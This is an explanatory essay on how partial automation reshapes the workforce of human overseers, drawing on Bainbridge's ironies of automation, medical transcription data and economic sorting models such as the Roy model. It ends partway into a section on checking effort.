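# How automation changes who the remaining human overseers are

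## How a worker becomes an overseer, and what can change

Partial automation means that a machine does some of the tasks in a job and people do the rest, which often includes checking the machine. An overseer is a person whose job includes checking, correcting or taking over from an automated system. Many overseers are pilots, translators, radiologists or clerks who used to do by hand what the machine now does. Once the machine arrives, this group can change. Some workers leave, people join who would not have wanted the old job, and those who stay may lose practice or interest. Economists study how people sort themselves into jobs, and psychologists and engineers in the field of human factors study how monitoring a machine affects people. Both kinds of research are relevant to whether the people left in a job can still catch the machine's mistakes.

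Partial automation can last. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. Adding data and computing power improves accuracy by less and less, so going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. A firm that minimises its costs will therefore often stop partway and keep people for the rest of the work. For tasks open to computer vision, the paper estimates that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost, mostly through partial automation. When many firms share one system, the cheapest choice is usually to automate most of the task and leave a small part to people.

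### One job before and after

Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' dictation into written reports. *Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001) described them listening through a headset, stopping the recording with a foot pedal and typing what they heard. Most training programmes wanted applicants who could already type 45 words a minute, and many employers tested typing, hearing, grammar and medical language before hiring. Some transcriptionists earned seven to nine cents per 65-character line. Speech recognition had reached a few specialities, such as radiology, where some transcriptionists typed less and edited more as a result.

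Editing is now the usual form of the job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, updated in October 2026, software most commonly prepares the first draft, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and corrects errors. The Bureau lists critical thinking among the important qualities for the job, but not typing speed. Shniper had expected speech recognition to make little difference to the number of workers, because someone would still have to fix the drafts. People do still fix them, but the occupation went from 97,260 jobs in 1999, a count that left out the many transcriptionists who worked for themselves, to about 42,000 in 2025.

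Shniper's example of a transcription error illustrates the skills the remaining person needs. The ilium is a bone in the hip and the ileum is part of the small intestine, but the two words sound the same. If the software picks the wrong one, the draft contains a correctly spelled word in a grammatical sentence, and replaying the recording will not help. The transcriptionist has to notice that something is off, then judge what the doctor meant and whether the software misheard or the doctor misspoke, which also happens. The transcriptionist then corrects the draft or, if it is hopeless, types the passage from the recording in the old way.

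Other descriptions of oversight involve much the same steps of noticing, judging and taking over. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate activity to reduce the system's risks, in which people monitor it and intervene when they need to. The paper describes the most demanding form of oversight as correcting wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately. An overseer who rejects every output catches every error but is useless, so checking skill, the ability to tell when a machine's output is wrong, includes knowing when it is right.

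The European Union's AI Act includes similar abilities in its legal requirements. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

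### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Some 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by late 2016, according to a 2017 tribute by Strauch that borrows its title.

Her argument begins with the designer, who sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and either stepping in or calling someone more experienced when it fails. Stepping in takes skill: an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around its target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who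 has spent years watching may be something like a novice again. The operator also has to step in when the process is already going wrong, which takes more skill than running it on an ordinary day.

Diagnosis also depends on practice. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was of little use without practical exercises. Operators also keep a mental picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have time to do so.

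Bainbridge argued that if a less skilled person does the watching and calls an expert when needed, the expert will be out of practice too. Restating her case in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) say that an unskilled watcher would not know what to look for. The difficulty is deeper when a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do. The overseer then cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

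Bainbridge described how workers lose skills over time, but she also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend both worries to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction. "Oversight degrades the overseer", they write, pointing both to experts whose skills waste away and to users who may never acquire them. Their position paper gathers evidence from other people's studies.

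An early experiment supports the part about newcomers. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, had 18 people either steer or watch a moving display whose behaviour sometimes changed. Those who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately. Practice at steering also made people better when they later only watched, but practice at watching did not help them when they later steered. So a former manual operator has some skill at noticing changes that someone who has only ever monitored lacks. The experiment did not test whether that skill lasts ten years, which researchers have since studied in airline pilots. Some other early studies seemed to favour automatic control, according to a review by MITRE, an American research organisation, though Kessel and Wickens found passive monitors generally slower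 over five years of experiments. Workload may partly explain the difference. Bainbridge cited work in which manual control did better on a simple task and the autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator.

Her argument is strongest where finding an error takes the same knowledge as doing the job. Transcription is a mixed case. The software took over the typing, a skill the checker doesn't need for finding errors. Telling "ileum" from "ilium" takes knowledge of medical language, which the job still exercises to some degree. The problem would be worse if a machine took over the understanding as well.

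### Skill, motivation and attention

An overseer can miss an error for lack of skill, motivation or attention. Skill is what a person can do when alert and trying. A transcriptionist who does not know that there are two words will miss the wrong one however hard she looks. Motivation is the willingness to put effort into checking. Attention is keeping one's mind on the output as it goes by, and vigilance is attention to rare signals sustained over a long period.

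*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes similar distinctions, drawing on philosophy. It lists four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Power depends largely on the controls and authority that come with the job. The other three correspond roughly to skill, attention and motivation. Its example of missing self-control is a person who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention inevitably wanders.

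Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant she described, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators evidently could do the work and wanted to, but they disliked watching, which Bainbridge counted among the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible".

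Pay can weaken motivation without affecting skill. Some transcriptionists still earn by volume, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a checker paid this way can earn more by reading less carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can come from a lack of skill, motivation or attention, so finding that overseers accept wrong outputs does not by itself show which is the cause. A short test with planted errors and a good reward comes closest to measuring skill. Varying the reward helps show the effect of motivation, and comparing the first half hour of a shift with the third hour helps show the effect of attention.

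### How the group changes

All three can also shift because different people do the job. The new job attracts different entrants. Shniper reported that transcriptionists liked the quick, steady pace and tangible results of their work, and someone who enjoys fast typing has less reason to choose a job correcting drafts. Among those already in the job, the ones with good alternatives can leave. The Roy model, in which people choose the occupation that pays them most given their mix of skills, can be used to predict who they will be. Employers who need fewer people also choose whom to keep, and they may have trouble choosing well because often nobody sees the errors a checker misses.

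Turnover can replace much of a workforce even when its size barely changes. The Bureau projects a loss of only 1,900 transcription jobs between 2025 and 2035, but about 6,200 openings a year, roughly 15% of the jobs, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Some jobs will turn over several times and others not at all, but by 2035 a large share of those checking drafts could be people who never transcribed without software.

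The work can also change the people who stay. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, uses the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts to raise the question of when she would lose her feel for a missing clause. The piece includes no measurements, but it describes a within-person change, which is a change in the skill or effort of someone who remains in the group. A composition effect, by contrast, is a change in the group's average caused by a change in who belongs to it.

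### Splitting a fall in the average

Suppose ten checkers take the same test before and after a machine takes over part of their job. On the first test, five catch 90% of the errors and five catch 70%, so the average is 80%. Before the second test, three newcomers who catch 60% replace three of the stronger checkers, and the seven who stay each get five percentage points worse.

| Checkers | Before | After |
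|---|---|---|
| 2 strong, who stay | 90% | 85% |
| 5 weaker, who stay | 70% | 65% |
| 3 strong, who leave | 90% | – |
| 3 newcomers | – | 60% |
| Average of the ten in the job | 80% | 67.5% |

The average has fallen by 12.5 points. The composition effect accounts for 9 of these, because replacing three people at 90 with three at 60 removes 90 points from the total for the ten. The remaining 3.5 come from within-person change, as the other seven people lost five points each, or 35 in total.

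Suppose a study reports only the two averages. The same figures would result if all ten checkers had stayed and each had lost 12.5 points, or if nobody had lost anything but newcomers at 65% had replaced all five strong checkers. The average can even stay the same while the veterans get worse. If the five strong checkers slip to 85% and people at 75% replace the five weaker ones, the group average is still 80%. To tell these cases apart, a study needs results for the same people at both dates and a record of who came and went. It also has to use the same test both times. Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the easy parts of a task. If the errors that remain are harder to spot, the catch rate on the job will drop even if nobody's ability has changed.

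Employers can use better pay and more careful hiring to change who becomes an overseer, and practice and job design to influence how the existing overseers work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that isn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention and deliberately maintaining their skills. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats the design of the overseer's work as a neglected condition for keeping people engaged.

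In the example, a practice programme that restored the five points each of the seven stayers had lost would raise the average from 67.5% to 71%. Persuading the three strong checkers to stay, instead of hiring the newcomers, would raise it to 75%. This gain of 7.5 points would be 9 if the three had not also lost five points each. Returning to 80% would take both measures, with practice for all ten workers.

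Recruitment may not explain the newcomers' 60%. The newcomers may be less able or less interested than the people they replaced, or they may be just as able but have arrived after the machine took over the work on which the others learned. The arithmetic counts both cases as composition, but in the second case better pay would do little and training might do a lot. The AI Act leaves the choice of remedy open. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article sets no test of whether the competence lasts.

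## Economic models of who stays and who leaves

In the example of the ten checkers, three strong ones left and three weaker people replaced them. Economists use models to predict who will leave a job like this and who will take it, based on what each person could earn there and elsewhere. The classic one is the Roy model, which comes from A. D. Roy's 1951 paper *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* and considers people choosing between hunting and fishing. The lecture slides *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) list three things that determine who hunts and who fishes: how skill at each varies across the population, how technology turns each skill into pay, and whether the good hunters are also the good fishers.

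People in the model choose tasks by comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if their skill at it, relative to their skill at other tasks, is greater than other people's. The best fisher on an island will still hunt if hunting pays her more, which leaves the fishing to less skilled people.

Heckman (2021), in *Generalized Roy Model*, describes a model of compositional effects, in which people move between jobs when pay changes, but each person's skill and the distribution of skill in the population stay the same. Any change in the average skill of the people in a job therefore comes from a change in who holds it. Their skills also differ from the population's because only people who gain by taking the job are in it (Heckman 2022, *Generalized Roy*).

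### Whether the people in a job are better than average

The usual version of the model assumes that the logarithm of pay follows a normal distribution. Job 1 is the job that a machine is about to change, and job 0 is the alternative. A person would have log pay of μ₁ + e₁ in job 1 and μ₀ + e₀ in job 0, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average log pay the whole population would earn in each job, and e₁ and e₀ are this person's differences from those averages. The standard deviations s₁ and s₀ measure the spread of e₁ and e₀ across people. Their covariance, s₀₁, is positive if people who would do well in one job would also tend to do well in the other.

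People choose the job that pays them more, so the choice depends on the difference e₁ − e₀. The standard deviation of this difference is s*, the square root of s₁² + s₀² − 2s₀₁. Let z be (μ₁ − μ₀)/s*, the average pay advantage of job 1 in units of s*. The average log pay of the people in job 1 is then

μ₁ + ((s₁² − s₀₁) / s*) × φ(z)/Φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. This area is also the share of people who choose job 1.

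The second term of the formula is the product of two quantities. The first is the average difference e₁ − e₀ among the people who choose job 1, which is s* × φ(z)/Φ(z). The second is the slope of a regression of e₁ on that difference. For each unit of the difference, e₁ is higher by (s₁² − s₀₁)/s*² on average.

Since φ(z)/Φ(z) is always positive, the people in the job are better at it than the average person would be if s₁² is greater than s₀₁. Equivalently, they are better if the correlation ρ between e₁ and e₀ is less than s₁/s₀. They are worse if the two abilities are strongly correlated and the alternative rewards differences in ability more, because very able people then have more to gain by leaving. Autor points out that the two jobs cannot both be filled by people who are worse than average at them, since that would require a correlation above 1.

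Two invented cases give an idea of the sizes.

| | Unrelated abilities | Closely related abilities, better rewarded elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ (spread in this job) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| s₀ (spread elsewhere) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pay level of those in the job, compared with μ₁, if half of people choose it | 29% above | 7% below |
| The same, if 16% of people choose it | 63% above | 13% below |

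The last row shows the effect of cutting average pay in the job by one s*. In the left-hand case, weaker workers tend to leave first, so the average ability of those who remain rises. In the right-hand case, stronger workers tend to leave first. A falling wage alone therefore doesn't show that a job has lost its best people. Autor works through the reverse change, a rise in the pay for college-level skill, and finds that the average ability of the college group falls if it started above average and rises if it started below.

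Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, found that most of the main implications hold even without a bell curve, as long as differences in skill have a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak and no very heavy tails.

### Four workers and a machine

Most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine may take over only one of them. Suppose a job pays a weighted sum of two skills, where a is skill at the task the machine will take over and b is skill at the rest of the job. Anyone can earn 5 elsewhere. When the machine arrives, the weight on a falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and the weight on b rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

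| Worker | Skill a | Skill b | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6.9 (takes the job) | 3.4 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6.4 (takes the job) | 5.4 (takes the job) |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.8 (takes the job) |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Before the change, A and B take the job, and their average for skill a is 8. After it, B and C take the job, and the average falls to 5, though nobody has lost any skill. The average for skill a across all four people is 5.75, so the workforce goes from well above the population average to below it. The workforce's average for skill b doubles from 3.5 to 7.

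Whether the new workforce is worse at oversight depends on which skill checking requires. If it requires skill a, the job has lost its best checker, but if it requires skill b, the workforce has improved a great deal. If it requires both equally, the average rises only slightly, from 5.75 to 6. Bainbridge's argument applies most when checking requires skill a. In medical transcription, checking requires mostly skill b, and people who type slowly but know their anatomy may now find the job more attractive.

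The example also assumes that A can still earn 5 elsewhere. If other employers install the same machine, skill a may lose value everywhere. If A could then earn only 3 elsewhere, A would stay for 3.4, and the average for skill a among A, B and C would be 6.3. Specialists are more likely to leave when only some of the jobs that use their skill have been automated, or when they are also good at something else. Retraining costs and attachment to a workplace also keep people from leaving.

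### If employers pay for checking

If checking the machine takes skill a and the employer pays for it, the weight on skill a falls less than it otherwise would. In the example, A stays if that weight is at least 43%, and C takes the job if it is at most 67%. B takes the job at any weight and D never does, so A, B and C all want the job when the weight is between 43% and 67%.

The employer could instead keep the new weights and add a bonus of 0.2 for every point of skill a. A would then earn 5.2, enough to stay, while D would earn 4.8, still too little to join. The average for skill a would be 6.3, and the bonuses would cost 3.8 in total. A flat rise of 1.7 for everyone would also keep A, but it would bring in D as well, lowering the average to 5.75 and raising the cost to 6.8. General pay rises are therefore a wasteful way to get better checkers, at least if the employer can tell who the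 better checkers are.

If the employer keeps the new pay and adds a hiring test that requires a score of at least 6 on skill a, C can no longer enter, but A still leaves because 3.4 is less than 5. Only B remains, so the average rises to 7 but the job loses half its workforce. Rules that require overseers to be competent, such as those in the AI Act, can keep unsuitable people out in this way, but they don't give suitable people a reason to stay.

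The formula for normally distributed pay also gives the average checking skill, q, of the people in the job, with two substitutions. The population's average q replaces μ₁, and the covariance of q and log pay in the job, minus the covariance of q and log pay elsewhere, replaces s₁² − s₀₁. In general, then, the people in the job are better checkers than average only if checking skill raises pay more in this job than it would elsewhere.

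Flat pay fails to keep good checkers whenever they can earn more in other jobs. The people who stay are those with the worst alternatives, who tend to be the weaker checkers. Payroll records would not reveal the problem, because everyone in the job earns the same.

Paying for checking skill is difficult because missed errors often leave no trace. An employer can plant errors and count how many each person finds, or pay for a qualification that correlates with the skill. Paying by volume rewards reading speed, so the job may attract people who approve drafts quickly. Paying more for caught errors can also make the same people try harder, but sorting models leave out effort.

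### A projection for language models

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) built a much larger version of the four-worker example, with 93 groups of occupations and 38 groups of tasks, and used it to project how large language models will affect pay.

Their central assumption is task bundling, which means that one worker must do several tasks together as one job. Most economists are probably better at analysing data than at writing emails, Freund and Mann observe, but they have to write the emails anyway. When a machine takes over a task, workers spread the time they save over their other tasks in the old proportions. A clerk who spent 40% of her time on records, 36% on customers and 24% on coordination would afterwards spend 60% on customers and 40% on coordination. If she stays, her log pay changes by

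a change common to everyone in the occupation + (share of time on the automated task) × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

with skills also in logarithms and the average weighted by how much time each remaining task takes. Suppose her skill at records is 0.5 higher than her average for the other tasks. She then loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or about 18% of her pay, compared with a colleague who is equally good at both. A colleague who was bad at records gains. If every occupation consisted of a single task, this term would vanish and all its workers would gain or lose the same.

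No survey tests people on 38 kinds of task, so Freund and Mann inferred workers' skills from their careers. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which has the jobs and pay of 6,033 American workers between 1979 and 2018. They illustrated the method with software engineers, who code, and economists, who code and write. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code and, given that, their pay as an economist shows how well they write. If someone has only been an economist, that suggests their coding was not good enough to make engineering the better choice. Freund and Mann fitted the model by finding the distribution of skills that makes all the observed jobs and wages most likely.

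The 38 task groups come from 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. A language model listed the skills each task needs, and an algorithm grouped tasks with similar requirements. Another language model estimated how people in each occupation divide their time. Freund and Mann found that this method agreed closely with a German survey in which workers reported their own time use. Only two occupations had a single task that took up more than half of workers' time, so bundling is very common.

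The main scenario fully automates one group of tasks, "Processing and Analyzing Records", which includes work such as computing payment schedules. This group was the most exposed to language models, according to scores published in 2023. In the scenario, the machine is only just good enough to be worth using. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who worked in them before automation lose on average.

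The explanation is that different people now hold these jobs. Those who leave the exposed occupations are highly specialised in processing records, and they lose the most because their next-best job pays less. Those who stay are about as specialised in record processing as the general population. They gain because they can spend more time on customers and coordination, where they are relatively good. Among lawyers, those who stay and gain are typically strong in communication and negotiation. The largest gains go to people who switch into the exposed occupations. They had stayed out because the jobs involved so much record processing, a barrier that automation removes.

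Freund and Mann also found that people's skill varies much more at processing records than at the manual tasks most exposed to industrial robots. In the model, automating a task at which skill varies widely tends to cause more movement in and out of jobs. Composition effects may therefore be larger with AI than with robots.

Freund and Mann project pay and do not discuss the quality of oversight, so applying their results to oversight is an inference. If someone still has to check the processed records, and checking takes skill at processing them, then the people who left were the best qualified to do it. The new entrants are people who avoided this kind of work.

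The inference has a weak point, because human time on the automated task falls to zero in this scenario, which leaves no checking to do. Freund and Mann's equations also allow for partial automation, by splitting a task in two and automating one half. Freund and Mann assume that people are equally good at both halves. If the half left to people is checking, this means assuming that good record processors are equally good at checking records. Their skill would then keep part of its weight, and fewer of them would leave than in the main scenario. How many would leave depends on how much time and pay employers give to checking.

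The model also exaggerates how readily people move. It has no costs of changing occupation, and only 18% of its workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the NLSY79. Workers' skills never change, so nobody retrains or gets out of practice. Freund and Mann think the results apply best to the first three to five years after automation. They also hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so pay does not fall when more workers enter an occupation. The model's predictions of where people move are more credible than its predictions of how many move, because it reproduces the tendency of people who change occupation to take jobs with similar tasks.

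### Removing hard tasks or easy ones

In Freund and Mann's model, a person can be good with records and bad with customers, or the other way round. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, instead place all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, and anyone who can do a task can do all the easier ones. Each occupation bundles a range of tasks, and its workers must be able to do all the ones that have not been automated, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter. Every occupation also has some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do.

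In this model, if automation removes easy tasks, experts have more time for the difficult ones and become more productive. Their pay rises, and people without the expertise still can't enter the occupation. If automation removes the last expert tasks, anyone can do what is left, so less expert people enter and pay drops to the level of other jobs that need no expertise.

Thompson gives the example of taxi driving in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Drivers needed deep knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation made it unnecessary. As a result, he said, wages fell but there were many more drivers.

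Computers took over many routine tasks from two kinds of clerk. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost mostly the simpler tasks and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more expert tasks, such as checking goods against specifications, and were left with counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
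| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by about a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number nearly tripled. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may also have fallen because each became more productive and employers did not need that much more bookkeeping.

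To see whether the pattern was general, they compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that specialists use words other people rarely meet. A task scores high if its description contains rare words that belong to a particular field. Occupations with higher scores generally pay more, even among occupations whose workers have similar education. There are exceptions, such as managers, who score too low for their pay because their tasks have vague descriptions like "prepare plans".

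When an occupation's tasks came to require more expertise, its pay rose and its employment fell relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of one standard deviation was associated with about 18% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower employment per decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with both pay and employment rising in occupations that gained tasks. Only the loss of expert tasks, rather than of tasks in general, was associated with an influx of workers.

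One standard deviation is a very large change, almost the gap between proofreaders and electricians. Clerical and administrative work had the largest increase in expertise of any broad group, but the rise was only about 0.12 standard deviations between 1980 and 2018. At the estimated rate, this predicts about 2% more pay. Pay for the two kinds of clerk changed much more than that, so other causes probably contributed, unless the expertise in their own tasks changed far more than in clerical work generally.

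The comparison so far is a correlation, and tasks may have disappeared for many reasons. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at the routine tasks in each occupation in 1977, many of which computers later replaced, and calculated how much expertise each occupation would have required without them. Pay rose by about 5% relative to other occupations where removing routine tasks would have raised expertise by one standard deviation, and relative pay fell where removing them would have lowered it.

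The results of this test are weaker for employment. There was no clear effect across all 300 occupations in the test. The expected fall appeared only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They justify this by their model's assumption that some work in every occupation cannot be automated, which was hardly true of telephone operators. Still, the finding about pay is firmer than the finding that less expert people come in.

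The data also describe the expertise that tasks require, not the expertise that workers have. When pay in an occupation falls, the newcomers may be less skilled, or the same people may be earning less. Autor and Thompson found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

For oversight, the model's most questionable assumption is that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. This is reasonable if the machine is reliable or its mistakes are obvious. Otherwise, it is the assumption Bainbridge warned against. A driver who never learnt the streets can follow the navigation system, but is less likely to notice a bad route. If employers required drivers to be able to judge routes, checking would itself be an expert task and would keep less expert people out. If employers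 do not test or pay for this ability, the job is open to everyone, however difficult the checking is.

### Technology that makes a task easier

AI can change who is able to do a task without taking it over. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025) distinguishes three effects of technology. Augmentation makes people more productive at a task, automation lets a machine do it alone, and simplification lowers the skill a person needs for it. In the paper's example, AI can help radiologists detect abnormalities, automate some screening and simplify the writing of reports.

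In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers have manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal skills, and they learn on the job at a rate that depends on the occupation. They consider what they will learn in a job as well as what it pays. Unlike Freund and Mann, Althoff and Reichardt let pay adjust as people move between occupations. They estimated the model from the NLSY79 and used language models to judge how generative AI would affect each task.

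The model predicts that average wages will rise by 24%. Wages for the bottom half of earners rise by more than 40%, while those at the top hardly change. Simplification accounts for all of the reduction in inequality, because it lets less skilled people compete for jobs that only highly skilled people could do before. Average pay falls in some expert occupations, including architects, engineers and executives, and employment typically rises where pay falls. Part of the fall in average pay comes from a change in the mix of workers, and part comes from competition.

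This too is mainly a projection. Althoff and Reichardt found that the occupations their model predicts will benefit grew as a share of total wages after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but by mid-2025 only about 8% of the predicted long-run effect had appeared.

Simplification could cause a problem for oversight that the paper does not discuss. A tool that lets a less skilled person produce an engineering drawing may not help that person find mistakes in it. The tool would then increase the number of people who can do the job but not the number who can check it. If the tool also makes errors easier to see, the newcomers may check quite well.

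Learning on the job adds a slower effect, because people who enter after automation will mostly build the skills that the new version of the job uses. Someone who spends ten years approving drawings may never learn to make one, however able she was at the start.

### When the models predict different overseers

The three models differ in what they assume about skill and pay.

| | Freund and Mann | Autor and Thompson | Althoff and Reichardt |
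|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 38 separate skills, so people can be strong at one and weak at another | One scale, so people who can do hard tasks can do all easier ones | Five kinds of skill, plus ability to learn |
| Do skills grow at work? | No | No | Yes |
| Can new entrants lower pay? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main evidence | Projection from past careers and pay | Changes in 303 occupations, 1980–2018 | Projection from past careers and pay, with some early data |

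When a machine takes over an easy task, Freund and Mann's model and Autor and Thompson's model can make opposite predictions about whether the human overseers will be good at that task. For example, a machine in an accounts office might start matching payments to invoices while people continue to resolve disputes with customers, which is harder. In Autor and Thompson's model, anyone who can resolve disputes can also match payments, so everyone who remains is able to check the machine. In Freund and Mann's model, the clerks who were best at matching payments leave. Those who stay or join are good with customers, but some may be poor at the task they have to check.

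If the machine takes over the hardest task instead, fewer of the overseers in both models will be able to do what the machine does. The models may differ on pay. Autor and Thompson expect it to fall as less expert people come in, while in Freund and Mann's model it can rise because the new workers are better suited to the remaining tasks. Rising pay in a partly automated job is therefore poor evidence that its workers can check the machine, since they may be earning more for something else.

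Which model fits better probably depends on the occupation. Autor and Thompson's single scale describes professions with long training fairly well, because people in them usually learn the simpler tasks on the way to the harder ones, as a radiologist learns normal anatomy before difficult diagnoses. Office jobs often combine largely unrelated tasks, and many people are good at only some of them, as in Freund and Mann's model.

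Even where the single scale fits at first, it may later stop fitting, because experts who learnt an easy task years ago may lose the skill once a machine does it for them. Both models assume that they keep it. Finding out which prediction holds in a given office would require giving the same planted errors to the clerks who stayed, the clerks who left and the newcomers, and none of the three papers includes such a test. Freund and Mann infer skill from pay and career choices, and Autor and Thompson measure the expertise of tasks, not of people. Althoff and Reichardt have measures of workers' skills, but only from when they entered the labour market, and infer later learning from careers and pay.

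## Models of checking effort, task preference and training

The sorting models leave out how hard people try. An overseer decides how much of the machine's output to check, and she may dislike checking. Whether she can still do the work herself depends partly on how much practice her employer gives her. Five theoretical models from 2025 and 2026 deal with these choices.

### Workers who choose how much to check

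*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. If she gives it to the AI, she chooses how much effort to put into checking the result, and she redoes the task by hand when she finds an error. Workers differ in how much effort the task takes them and in their verification reliability, which determines how many errors they find for a given amount of checking.

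If the worker uses the AI, the chance that the task ends up right is

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

where p_a is the AI's chance of getting it right, p_w is the worker's chance when she works by hand, and φ is the chance that she spots an error. More effort raises φ, but with diminishing returns.

The worker weighs success against her own effort. In the paper's main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. She succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose working by hand costs her 2. If she submits the AI's output unchecked, she loses 1.4 from the extra failures but saves 2 in effort, so she is better off. The employer loses 2.6 from the extra failures and saves only 0.6. The worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is and makes no reasoning error,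 so this is not automation bias in the psychological sense.

A worker who is good at checking makes a different choice. The table applies the same parameters to four invented workers.

| Worker | Cost to her of working by hand | Verification reliability | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Value to employer without AI | Value to employer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 75% | 65% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
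| B | 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 70% | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 75% | 79% | 6.3 | 8.1 |

With AI, A checks nothing, B checks a little, and C and D catch more than half of the errors. In the paper's example, the employer keeps only workers worth at least 6.4 to it, so it keeps A, B and C before AI is introduced and C and D afterwards. This composition effect improves the workforce's checking, but only if the employer can tell good checkers from bad ones. Even if the employer learned the true result of every task, B would do at least as well as C over 50 tasks about one time in eight.

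Behaviour can also change abruptly. A poor checker works by hand if the effort this takes is slightly below 1.4 and passes on everything unchecked if it is slightly above. Better AI can also make her switch. Suppose that working by hand takes an effort of 1 and the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. Her loss from the extra failures when she relies on the AI falls from 1.4 to 0.7, which is less than the effort of working by hand. She therefore stops working by hand, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. A small gain in checking skill can do harm in the same way, if it makes using the AI just worthwhile for someone who used to do better by hand. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters tested a related prediction, that people make less effort when they have better AI.

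These losses arise because the worker and the employer value success and effort differently. If their interests were the same, access to AI could not make the employer worse off. The employer in the model judges only results. An employer who could see how people worked might reward checking directly or require some tasks to be done by hand. Huang and colleagues tried giving the worker part of the employer's benefit from success, and found that this improved quality for a narrower range of workers than better AI did.

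Workers in the model never reject a correct output, which is one of the two mistakes a checker can make. Huang and colleagues illustrated how to fit the model with data on one clinician from a chest X-ray experiment, excluding cases in which the clinician seemed to override a correct AI reading. In the 38 remaining cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% with AI. One clinician is too few to test the model. The model also holds verification reliability fixed, so workers never get better or worse at checking.

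### Finding out who minds checking

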